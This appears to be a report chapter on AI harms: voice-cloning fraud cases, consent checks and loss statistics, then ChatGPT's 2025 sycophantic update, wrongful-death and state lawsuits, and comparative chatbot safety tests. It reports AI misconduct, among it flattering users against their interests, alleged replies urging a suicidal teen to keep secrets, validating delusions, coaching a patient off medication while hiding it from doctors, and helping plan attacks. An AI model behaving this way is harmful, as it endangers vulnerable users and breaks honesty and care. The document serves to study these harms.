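A call leaves much less evidence than a conversation with a chatbot. Chatbot companies usually store what both sides wrote, and relatives can find it on a phone afterwards, as Thongbue Wongbandue's daughter did. Most people don't record their calls. The phone company logs numbers and times, and the cloning service may keep the audio it generated, but neither has a record of what happened on the call. The victim often has only the memory of a voice, and can't tell from that whether the voice was cloned or belonged to an accomplice who sobbed convincingly.

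### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's. It falsely suggested that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted organising it. He had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but Phillips did not know about the scheme, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

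This clone was unusually easy to trace because the same recording reached thousands of phones and some people's voicemail saved it. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic audio, concluded that the voice was made with software from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. A magician in New Orleans said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording.

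In May 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer, its first involving generative AI, Fortune (2024) reports. The FCC confirmed the fine in September under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits callers from displaying a false number to defraud or harm people. The calls had appeared to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The largest penalty in the case was therefore for the false caller ID rather than the cloned voice, and Kramer could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist.

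Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). American phone companies have to vouch for the numbers their customers display, and Lingo had given these calls the highest level of assurance. This safeguard is easier to enforce than a ban on cloned voices because a phone company can check who owns a number without judging whether a voice is real.

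New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll, because the national party had not approved it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge (Associated Press, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict which argument succeeded. But New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) notes that Kramer had admitted creating the calls, so difficulty tracing the voice doesn't explain the acquittal. The prosecution failed under laws that lawmakers had written for other kinds of election interference.

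The harm to the election is also uncertain. Biden won the primary easily through write-in votes, and there is no good estimate of how many people the call kept at home.

### A faked kidnapping in California

Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising. Over the next five hours Del Mastro followed his orders and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When she didn't, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

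Arshad reports that the police are investigating and that Del Mastro doesn't expect to get the money back. The loss is better established than the use of AI. Del Mastro was sure she had heard her daughter's voice, but CNN reports only that she suspects AI, and no published analysis of a recording confirms it.

If the voice was a clone, one prepared clip would have been enough, because the voice was on the line only briefly and the man gave all the instructions. Fraudsters were faking kidnappings long before they could clone voices. They had an accomplice scream in the background and relied on the parent's panic. A clone makes the trick more convincing because the scream can sound like the parent's own child. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they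 know.

Del Mastro could have exposed the fraud by phoning her daughter at the start, which is presumably why the caller kept her so busy. Hyun recommends that families agree on a code word in advance. A code word works equally well against a clone and a human impostor, so no one has to tell them apart.

### Six products and their consent checks

In March 2025 the American consumer group Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

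The other two of the six companies did more to check for consent. Resemble AI asked users to record the voice live instead of uploading a file, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement aloud, which the testers considered somewhat effective.

Someone can get past even Descript's check by cloning a voice on a service that asks only for a ticked box, then having the clone read Descript's consent statement. But someone who already has a clone usually has no reason to use Descript. A strict check at one company therefore protects that company's product but does little for the person whose voice is at risk, unless other companies adopt it too.

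Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test used a small sample and relied on information that companies supplied about themselves, and that some companies did not reply. The test also did not measure how often criminals used the products, only what the products allowed. Grace Gedye, who wrote the study, acknowledged to Claburn of The Register, a technology news site, that matters are further complicated by open-source cloning software, which people can run without any company's consent check.

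Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law. The group later gave the Federal Trade Commission a petition with more than 75,000 signatures, asking it to investigate voice-cloning companies and resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. The existing rule, from 2024, covers only the impersonation of businesses and government agencies. The agency's original proposal to extend it to individuals could also have applied to companies that supply a tool when they have reason to know that customers will use it for impersonation.

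In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint against Speechify with the FTC and state attorneys general, alleging that the company still relies on little more than a ticked box to establish consent. If that is right, Speechify had not fixed the main weakness 16 months after the test. No one has published a repeat of the full test, so it is unclear whether the other companies have improved.

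### What the official losses include

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). That was 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
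| Fake business emails and payment requests | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

None of these rows covers cloned voices alone. AI-related investment fraud includes both fake celebrity videos and chat messages that a program wrote for thousands of targets. General assistants may well have written some of those messages, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole $893 million as harm from voice and video tools.

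The closest figure to Del Mastro's case is for "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams, about 0.5 per cent of the AI-related total. The report describes voice cloning as the method, but doesn't make clear whether the $5 million excludes calls in which a person imitated the voice without AI.

FTC figures are much larger but even less specific. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The total includes scams by text, email and social media as well as calls, and the agency's announcement doesn't mention AI. About $1.9 billion went to people posing as businesses or government agencies, and the agency didn't break down the rest in its announcement. The Consumer Federation of America cited the $3.5 billion when it announced its complaint against Speechify,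 but nobody knows how much of that sum involved cloned voices, whether from Speechify or elsewhere.

All these figures leave out victims who never complain. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost money to scams in 2025 and that 12 per cent of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If the same share applies to victims, 1.8 million people lost money to such scams, about 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI.

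Neither source establishes how the fraudsters worked. AI-related complaints account for a small share of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, and the FBI argues from this that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the share would also be small if most of those frauds didn't use AI. Victims may also mistake a good human actor for a voice clone.

A single case can also dominate a category. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. That is almost as much as the total losses from AI-related payment fraud that American businesses reported to the FBI for 2025. The FBI's published tables don't include AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so we can't tell from them whether such losses are rising.

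In the FBI's data, people over 60 suffered 39 per cent of AI-related losses, close to their 37 per cent share of losses from all complaints. Gallup found no difference by age in how likely people were to fall victim. AI fraud is nonetheless often described as a crime against the old.

### New harm or displaced harm?

New harm, unlike displaced harm, would not have happened without the new product. Many voice frauds fall between the two, because the criminal would have tried to cheat someone anyway and the cloned voice only made it easier.

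Suppose a gang makes 1,000 fake kidnapping calls a month with an accomplice crying in the background, and ten families pay. With cloned voices, the gang has time for 1,500 calls and 3% of the families pay, which makes 45. An incident database could list 45 AI frauds, but none of them moved from a chatbot and only 35 are additional. The other ten are frauds the gang would have committed by the old method, and they count as displacement only if a measure against that method caused the change.

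Voice-cloning fraud probably didn't move over from chatbots. The text chatbots of 2023 couldn't imitate a daughter's voice, however lax their rules were, so tightening those rules gave fraudsters no reason to switch. The timing doesn't suggest a later move either. Arshad notes that Fortune has reported on fraudsters cloning relatives' voices since March 2023, only weeks after the Bing chatbot scandal.

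Cloned voices could still reasonably be treated as part of the same shift. The Biden call came a month before Sewell Setzer's death, when attention was beginning to spread beyond the flagship assistants. Large AI developers had also built voice-cloning technology. Microsoft described a system in January 2023 that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech, and OpenAI described one in March 2024 that needed 15 seconds. Both companies withheld general release because of the risk of misuse, while specialist firms required users only to tick a box. Fraudsters could therefore use the specialist firms' products more easily than those of the more cautious developers.

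This supports the location claim if that claim covers generative AI as a whole. It doesn't support the displacement claim, because fraudsters can't have moved from products that OpenAI and Microsoft never released to them. Remedies such as age checks, limits on long conversations and less flattering replies might protect a companion app's users, but they wouldn't have helped Del Mastro, who wasn't using an AI product.

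Counting voice fraud makes a large difference to any total, since Atherton listed 38 of the 101 database entries from August to October 2025 under deepfakes, a group that includes fake video as well as voices. If flagship assistants accounted for 20 of 40 chatbot incidents, adding 40 voice frauds would cut their share from 50 per cent to 25, even though the assistants had become no safer and no one had stopped using them.

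## ChatGPT in 2025: the sycophantic update and the wrongful-death suits

ChatGPT is the best-known flagship chatbot, and its record is the strongest evidence against the claim that serious harm now happens mostly outside the flagships. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Starting that August, families sued OpenAI over suicides, a killing and an overdose. By October 2026, nine American states had also sued.

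### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this harms their interests or contradicts the facts, can arise unintentionally. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that led to sycophancy in ChatGPT.

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to continue text, and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

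Rewarding a model for user approval can conflict with rewarding it for quality. Suppose someone asks about putting their savings into a doubtful business. On a scale from 0 to 1, a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the reward and approval the rest, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than 37.5 per cent of the reward. If this happens across many prompts, the model learns to flatter people about other things too.

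Users also give their approval too early. Someone can press thumbs-up seconds after reading that a plan is brilliant, but won't know for months whether it worked. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An agreeable reply may confirm a distressed person's worst thoughts. OpenAI said the April version also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

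### The update of 25 April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of the April 2025 update, in May 2024 and had changed its personality several times since. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was true in general. Outsiders can't check this account because OpenAI doesn't publish its reward signals or their weights, but a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing explanation.

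OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The results of its automated tests were good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measured much the same approval that had distorted the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

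Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

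About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the faulty update could reach far more people than any companion app. Because OpenAI controlled the system centrally, it could also withdraw the update from everyone within days. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat it as a reason to block a launch.

But withdrawing the update only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, probably the one Adam Raine had been using when he died two weeks before.

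### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

Raine's parents found his chats when they searched his devices after his death, and their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), quotes the chats at length. Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. That autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and empty, and in December that he found it calming to know he could end his life. ChatGPT told him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

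The parents allege that from January ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes mentioning crisis services. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. They also allege that it offered to write the first draft of a suicide note and gave him technical advice on the night he died.

ChatGPT also allegedly encouraged secrecy, which is at least as troubling. When Raine said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything. Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and added, "Let’s make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

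Sewell Setzer chose to talk to a romantic character on an app built for that purpose, while Raine went to ChatGPT for homework help. According to his parents, he began confiding in it after months of friendly answers to ordinary questions. A parent who had blocked every companion app would still have let him use ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI's systems flagged

OpenAI's moderation system scores messages for signs of self-harm. The Raines' lawyers say it flagged 377 messages in Raine's chats, of which 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. By their count, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. They also count 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT, though the second figure doesn't measure encouragement, because a reply urging someone to phone a crisis line mentions suicide too.

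Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that rate, 20 flagged messages a week are fewer than one in 200, so a reviewer who read a few at random would probably have noticed nothing. Anyone tracking the account would have seen the weekly number of flagged messages grow about eightfold in four months. According to the lawyers, the last photograph he uploaded scored zero for self-harm, although the earlier conversations made its meaning clear. Filters that judge each message separately had the same weakness on Character.AI.

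OpenAI's own tests also point to long conversations as a weakness. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for its successor, GPT-5, that included tests with several turns of conversation, and GPT-4o scored 73.5 per cent on those. The perfect score was therefore a poor guide to how the model behaved with someone who kept talking. Developers usually choose difficult cases for such tests, so the lower score doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations went wrong.

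### A complaint about GPT-4o's design

Raine died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' suit concerns the normal product, not one faulty release. That makes the suit a more serious challenge to the location claim, because GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model for over a year.

The parents allege that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google event and compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. They object to the model's memory, human-sounding sympathy, flattery, and habit of inviting users to continue. They also point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, and argue that OpenAI could have made it refuse in these conversations too. The comparison works well for technical instructions, which a company can forbid outright, but less well for expressions of sympathy, because refusing all talk of suicide can isolate a lonely user, as word blocks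 could on Nomi.

The *Raine v. OpenAI first amended complaint* also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules twice. According to the complaint, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse when a user asked about self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI told it instead to give users a space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead.

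After the second change, Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and his messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits his parents' theory, but he may also have written more because he was getting worse, and the system was already flagging messages every week in December.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its court answer of November 2025, OpenAI said Raine had serious risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, before he used ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's permission for under-18s and prohibited using the service for self-harm.

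If he had been suicidal for years, it is harder to be confident that he would have lived without ChatGPT. That history would not excuse dangerous replies, because a company with hundreds of millions of users must expect some of them to be suicidal.

ChatGPT repeatedly referred Raine to crisis services, as a safety team would want, but the value of those referrals depends on what followed. The parents' lawyers describe a pattern in which Raine asked about a method, received information with a perfunctory mention of crisis services, and then asked for more. If that is accurate, both sides' descriptions of the chats can be true.

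OpenAI's point about its terms is its weakest. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded that Raine was 16. If so, OpenAI had stored his age and let the conversation continue, which makes it hard for the company to blame him for being too young.

### From one suit to a coordinated proceeding

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

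Crowell & Moring describes all seven suits as wrongful-death litigation, but three of the plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over harm to themselves. Death counts based on such descriptions will therefore be too high.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and that his estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, in December. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he wasn't crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother had tried to kill him. Its complaint also mentions his divorce and alcohol abuse.

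On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state one. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o's design caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that he also doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

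By then most of the California cases were in a single proceeding. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), although the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. Murphy paused the cases until they had a trial judge. In the proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), one judge handles the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but each plaintiff still has a separate claim.

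By mid-2026 there were at least 18 cases, and some of the newer ones involved neither companionship nor suicide. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents say ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs, but that GPT-4o discussed doses and combinations with the authority of a doctor. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Nelson had used a version that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

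Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and urged her to hide it from her doctors. Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she expressed worry at least 158 times. In one reply, ChatGPT told her she had absolutely no reason to worry. OpenAI again said that the case concerned an older version and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies.

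Wan's case shows that sycophancy can kill even when the user has no emotional bond with the chatbot. She had job interviews coming up and wanted to stop taking a drug that she feared was affecting her speech. A model trained to please will tend to support a plan the user already favours. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would have committed malpractice by taking her off a medicine that was clearly working.

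### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The eight suits therefore amount to a single argument and do not reflect independent investigations.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, particularly to parents, while its products were harmful. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and computer crimes by autonomous agents. They describe sycophancy as a way to keep users engaged and dependent, much as other suits have described the design of social networks. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

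This approach may suit the states better than the families. A family has to persuade a court that ChatGPT caused a particular death, while a state can focus on what OpenAI told the public. The states could therefore win without a court deciding whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

The families' cases were still unresolved on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. If no case reaches trial, the public may never learn much more about causation, as happened when Character.AI settled.

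### ChatGPT and violence against others

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. One victim's family sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. By October the company faced three suits in a Florida federal court over the shooting.

OpenAI replied that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Judge Conway had allowed product claims against Character.AI in another Florida federal court, but her decision doesn't bind the judge in this case.

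The defence about factual information is stronger here than it would be in the Raine case. Many facts useful to an attacker are harmless when almost anyone else has them, and he could have found them with a search engine. The defence is weaker if the rest of the conversation made his intentions plain, so the court may have to consider all his messages together.

The Connecticut case is different because ChatGPT allegedly strengthened the motive. If a paranoid man asks whether his mother is spying on him, a less agreeable model might disagree and suggest that he see a doctor. Making the model less agreeable would do little to stop a man who has already decided to attack strangers and only wants information. OpenAI would have to recognise the danger and either refuse to help him or alert someone, which could mean reporting novelists and worried students to the police.

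Violence also includes threats to people the user knows. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. A court can block a user's account on a hosted assistant, but this order didn't prevent the man from using a different chatbot.

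### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had made significant progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance with the new model. Many users hated the change. Some missed GPT-4o's style, and others felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

Luka had similarly backed down after removing erotic role-play from Replika. OpenAI did the same despite being far larger, so a developer's size offers limited protection against this kind of pressure.

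In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was several hundred thousand people. Users campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", but OpenAI removed the model on 13 February.

Wan had died the day before, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. She could use GPT-4o that winter only because the protests had led OpenAI to reverse its first decision to withdraw it. OpenAI considered GPT-4o more sycophantic than its successor, but nobody can say whether another model would have discouraged her plan.

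The allegations extend beyond GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the model was removed. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account. In January he asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents say that over three months it led him on to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although it had his age. On 30 March he asked directly about ending his life, and no one alerted his parents in the 23 days before he died.

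Published accounts don't name the model he used. The conversations began while subscribers could still use GPT-4o, so it may have played some part, but it was no longer in the app when he asked that question.

### Three replies for the location claim

A defender of the location claim can point to how many people use ChatGPT. If its 500 million weekly users die by suicide at about the worldwide rate of nine per 100,000 a year, about 45,000 will do so each year even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. A list of users who died is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT causes suicides. Raine's case is serious because of what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to him.

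The size of ChatGPT's audience may be a good defense on risk per user, but it doesn't support the location claim, which is about where incidents occur. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users before it excluded minors, or about one for every 25 people who used ChatGPT each week. Even if each Character.AI user were ten times as likely to come to serious harm, ChatGPT would still account for two and a half times as many cases.

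Another reply is that people like Raine used ChatGPT as a companion, so their cases belong with the companion apps. OpenAI's account of the April update partly supports this, since the company said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. The reply also helps explain the harm, because both Raine and Setzer confided in a chatbot for months. But if ChatGPT counts as a companion app whenever someone confides in it, no case like Raine's could ever be counted against a flagship. The reply also doesn't cover Nelson and Wan, who wanted advice about drugs and medicine, or the Florida State University shooting.

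The companion reply doesn't support the displacement claim either. Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and nothing in his parents' account suggests he was looking to replace a companion app.

The defender's best reply is about timing, because a suit filed in 2026 may concern a version of ChatGPT from 2025.

| Case | Date of death | Date of suit | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 4½ months |
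| Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | May 2026 | 13 months |
| Sam Nelson | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| Connecticut | August 2025 | December 2025 | 4 months |
| Bowen Wan | 12 February 2026 | October 2026 | 8 months |
| Mathias Habib | 22 April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months |

The wave of suits in 2026 is therefore compatible with ChatGPT already becoming safer, so this part of the reply holds. However, sorting the cases by date of death further weakens the idea that harm moved away from the flagships. Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer, who used Character.AI, died in November 2023 and February 2024. The deaths in the ChatGPT suits listed here began more than a year later, so the best-known cases involved a companion app first and a flagship later.

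That order may partly reflect what lawyers were looking for. Other families learned from Garcia's suit that they could sue a chatbot's developer over a death, but relatives of people who had died earlier may never have thought to check ChatGPT. The delay of four to 13 months between a death and a lawsuit also limits what anyone can conclude about newer models, since a suit over a death in late 2026 might not be filed until well into 2027.

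## The same tests put to general assistants and companion apps

Unlike a lawsuit, a test can examine the current version of a chatbot. Testers can also put the same question to a famous chatbot and an obscure one, so their results don't depend on which products journalists and lawyers are watching.

The harm a chatbot does depends on how many people ask it dangerous questions, how often it answers badly, and how often a bad answer leads to injury. Tests measure only how often it answers badly.

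### Simulated teenagers in a crisis

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with urgent problems, including suicidal thoughts and a sexual assault. They held 75 conversations with 25 chatbots and compared the companies' policies.

| | Companion apps (15) | General assistants (10) |
|---|---|---|
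| Median monthly visits | 1.8 million | 152 million |
| Policy on self-harm content | 47% | 100% |
| Policy on sexual content | 53% | 90% |
| Policy on violent content | 73% | 90% |
| Some form of age verification | 33% | 40% |
| Minimum age of 18 | 60% | 40% |

The gap in self-harm policies is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a sample this small. If the type of product made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time. But a company can publish a policy without enforcing it.

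Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that companion apps' answers were also worse than general assistants' on all five measures: appropriateness, empathy, clarity, referral to help, and recognising when a professional should take over. The empathy result is surprising because warmth is a main selling point of companion apps.

General assistants still failed to refer the supposed teenager to a helpline or similar resource in about a quarter of conversations. That is only seven or eight failures in about 30 conversations, an average of three per chatbot, so from sampling error alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12 to 45 per cent. Brewster also cautioned that his team had not compared the chatbots with real clinicians, so it is hard to say how good any of the advice was. For both reasons, the study is more useful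 for comparing the two kinds of product than for judging how well either performs.

Three conversations also can't show whether a persona's behavior gets worse after six weeks of nightly romantic conversation. The tests could therefore understate the gap between companion apps and general assistants, because people spend so long with companion personas. However, Adam Raine's parents describe a similar deterioration in ChatGPT over the months he used it.

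### Help with planning an attack

The advantage of general assistants is much less clear when users ask about violence. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* says they modelled the scenarios on real attacks in the United States and the European Union.

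Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of it. The eight included both companion apps in the test, Character.AI and Replika, as well as the general assistants ChatGPT and Gemini. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Meta AI and Perplexity, a search-based assistant, helped in nearly every exchange.

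General assistants had both the best and the worst results, so that category is a poor guide to how a product will handle such a request. My AI did better than ChatGPT, although it had given romantic tips to a supposed 12-year-old in 2023, so a bot may now be better or worse than its reputation.

Character.AI failed in a different way, by encouraging violence in seven cases. That is about one response in ten if the researchers divided their 700-odd responses evenly among the chatbots. Counting both this encouragement and answers to questions about rifles as "assistance" hides the difference. Character.AI also closed open-ended chat to minors on 25 November, during the testing period, so some of its answers may come from a version that 13-year-olds would soon be unable to use.

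A test of a chatbot's answers also doesn't measure what the company does once it notices a dangerous user. The Center's summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, describes a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT and banned the account, but they did not alert the police.

### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media, which rates products for families, gives companion apps its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", for anyone under 18. Its review, *Character.AI*, says a standard assistant "may be less risky" for a teenager who wants someone to listen without judging.

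Common Sense Media's view of ChatGPT became harsher over 14 months. In August 2025 it rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and safer than companion bots, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. It raised the rating to high risk that October, and in November it called ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for mental health support. In October 2026 it extended the unacceptable rating to the whole product for everyone under 18, matching its rating of Character.AI.

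This doesn't show that ChatGPT got worse or that the two products are equally dangerous. The October 2026 assessment merged two previously separate sets of tests, so the mental health results now counted towards the main rating. Common Sense Media also rates products on how severe and how likely a harm would be, so a few grave failures can outweigh many good answers. And because "unacceptable" is the lowest of five ratings, a bad product and a much worse one can both receive it.

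### OpenAI's figures on distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

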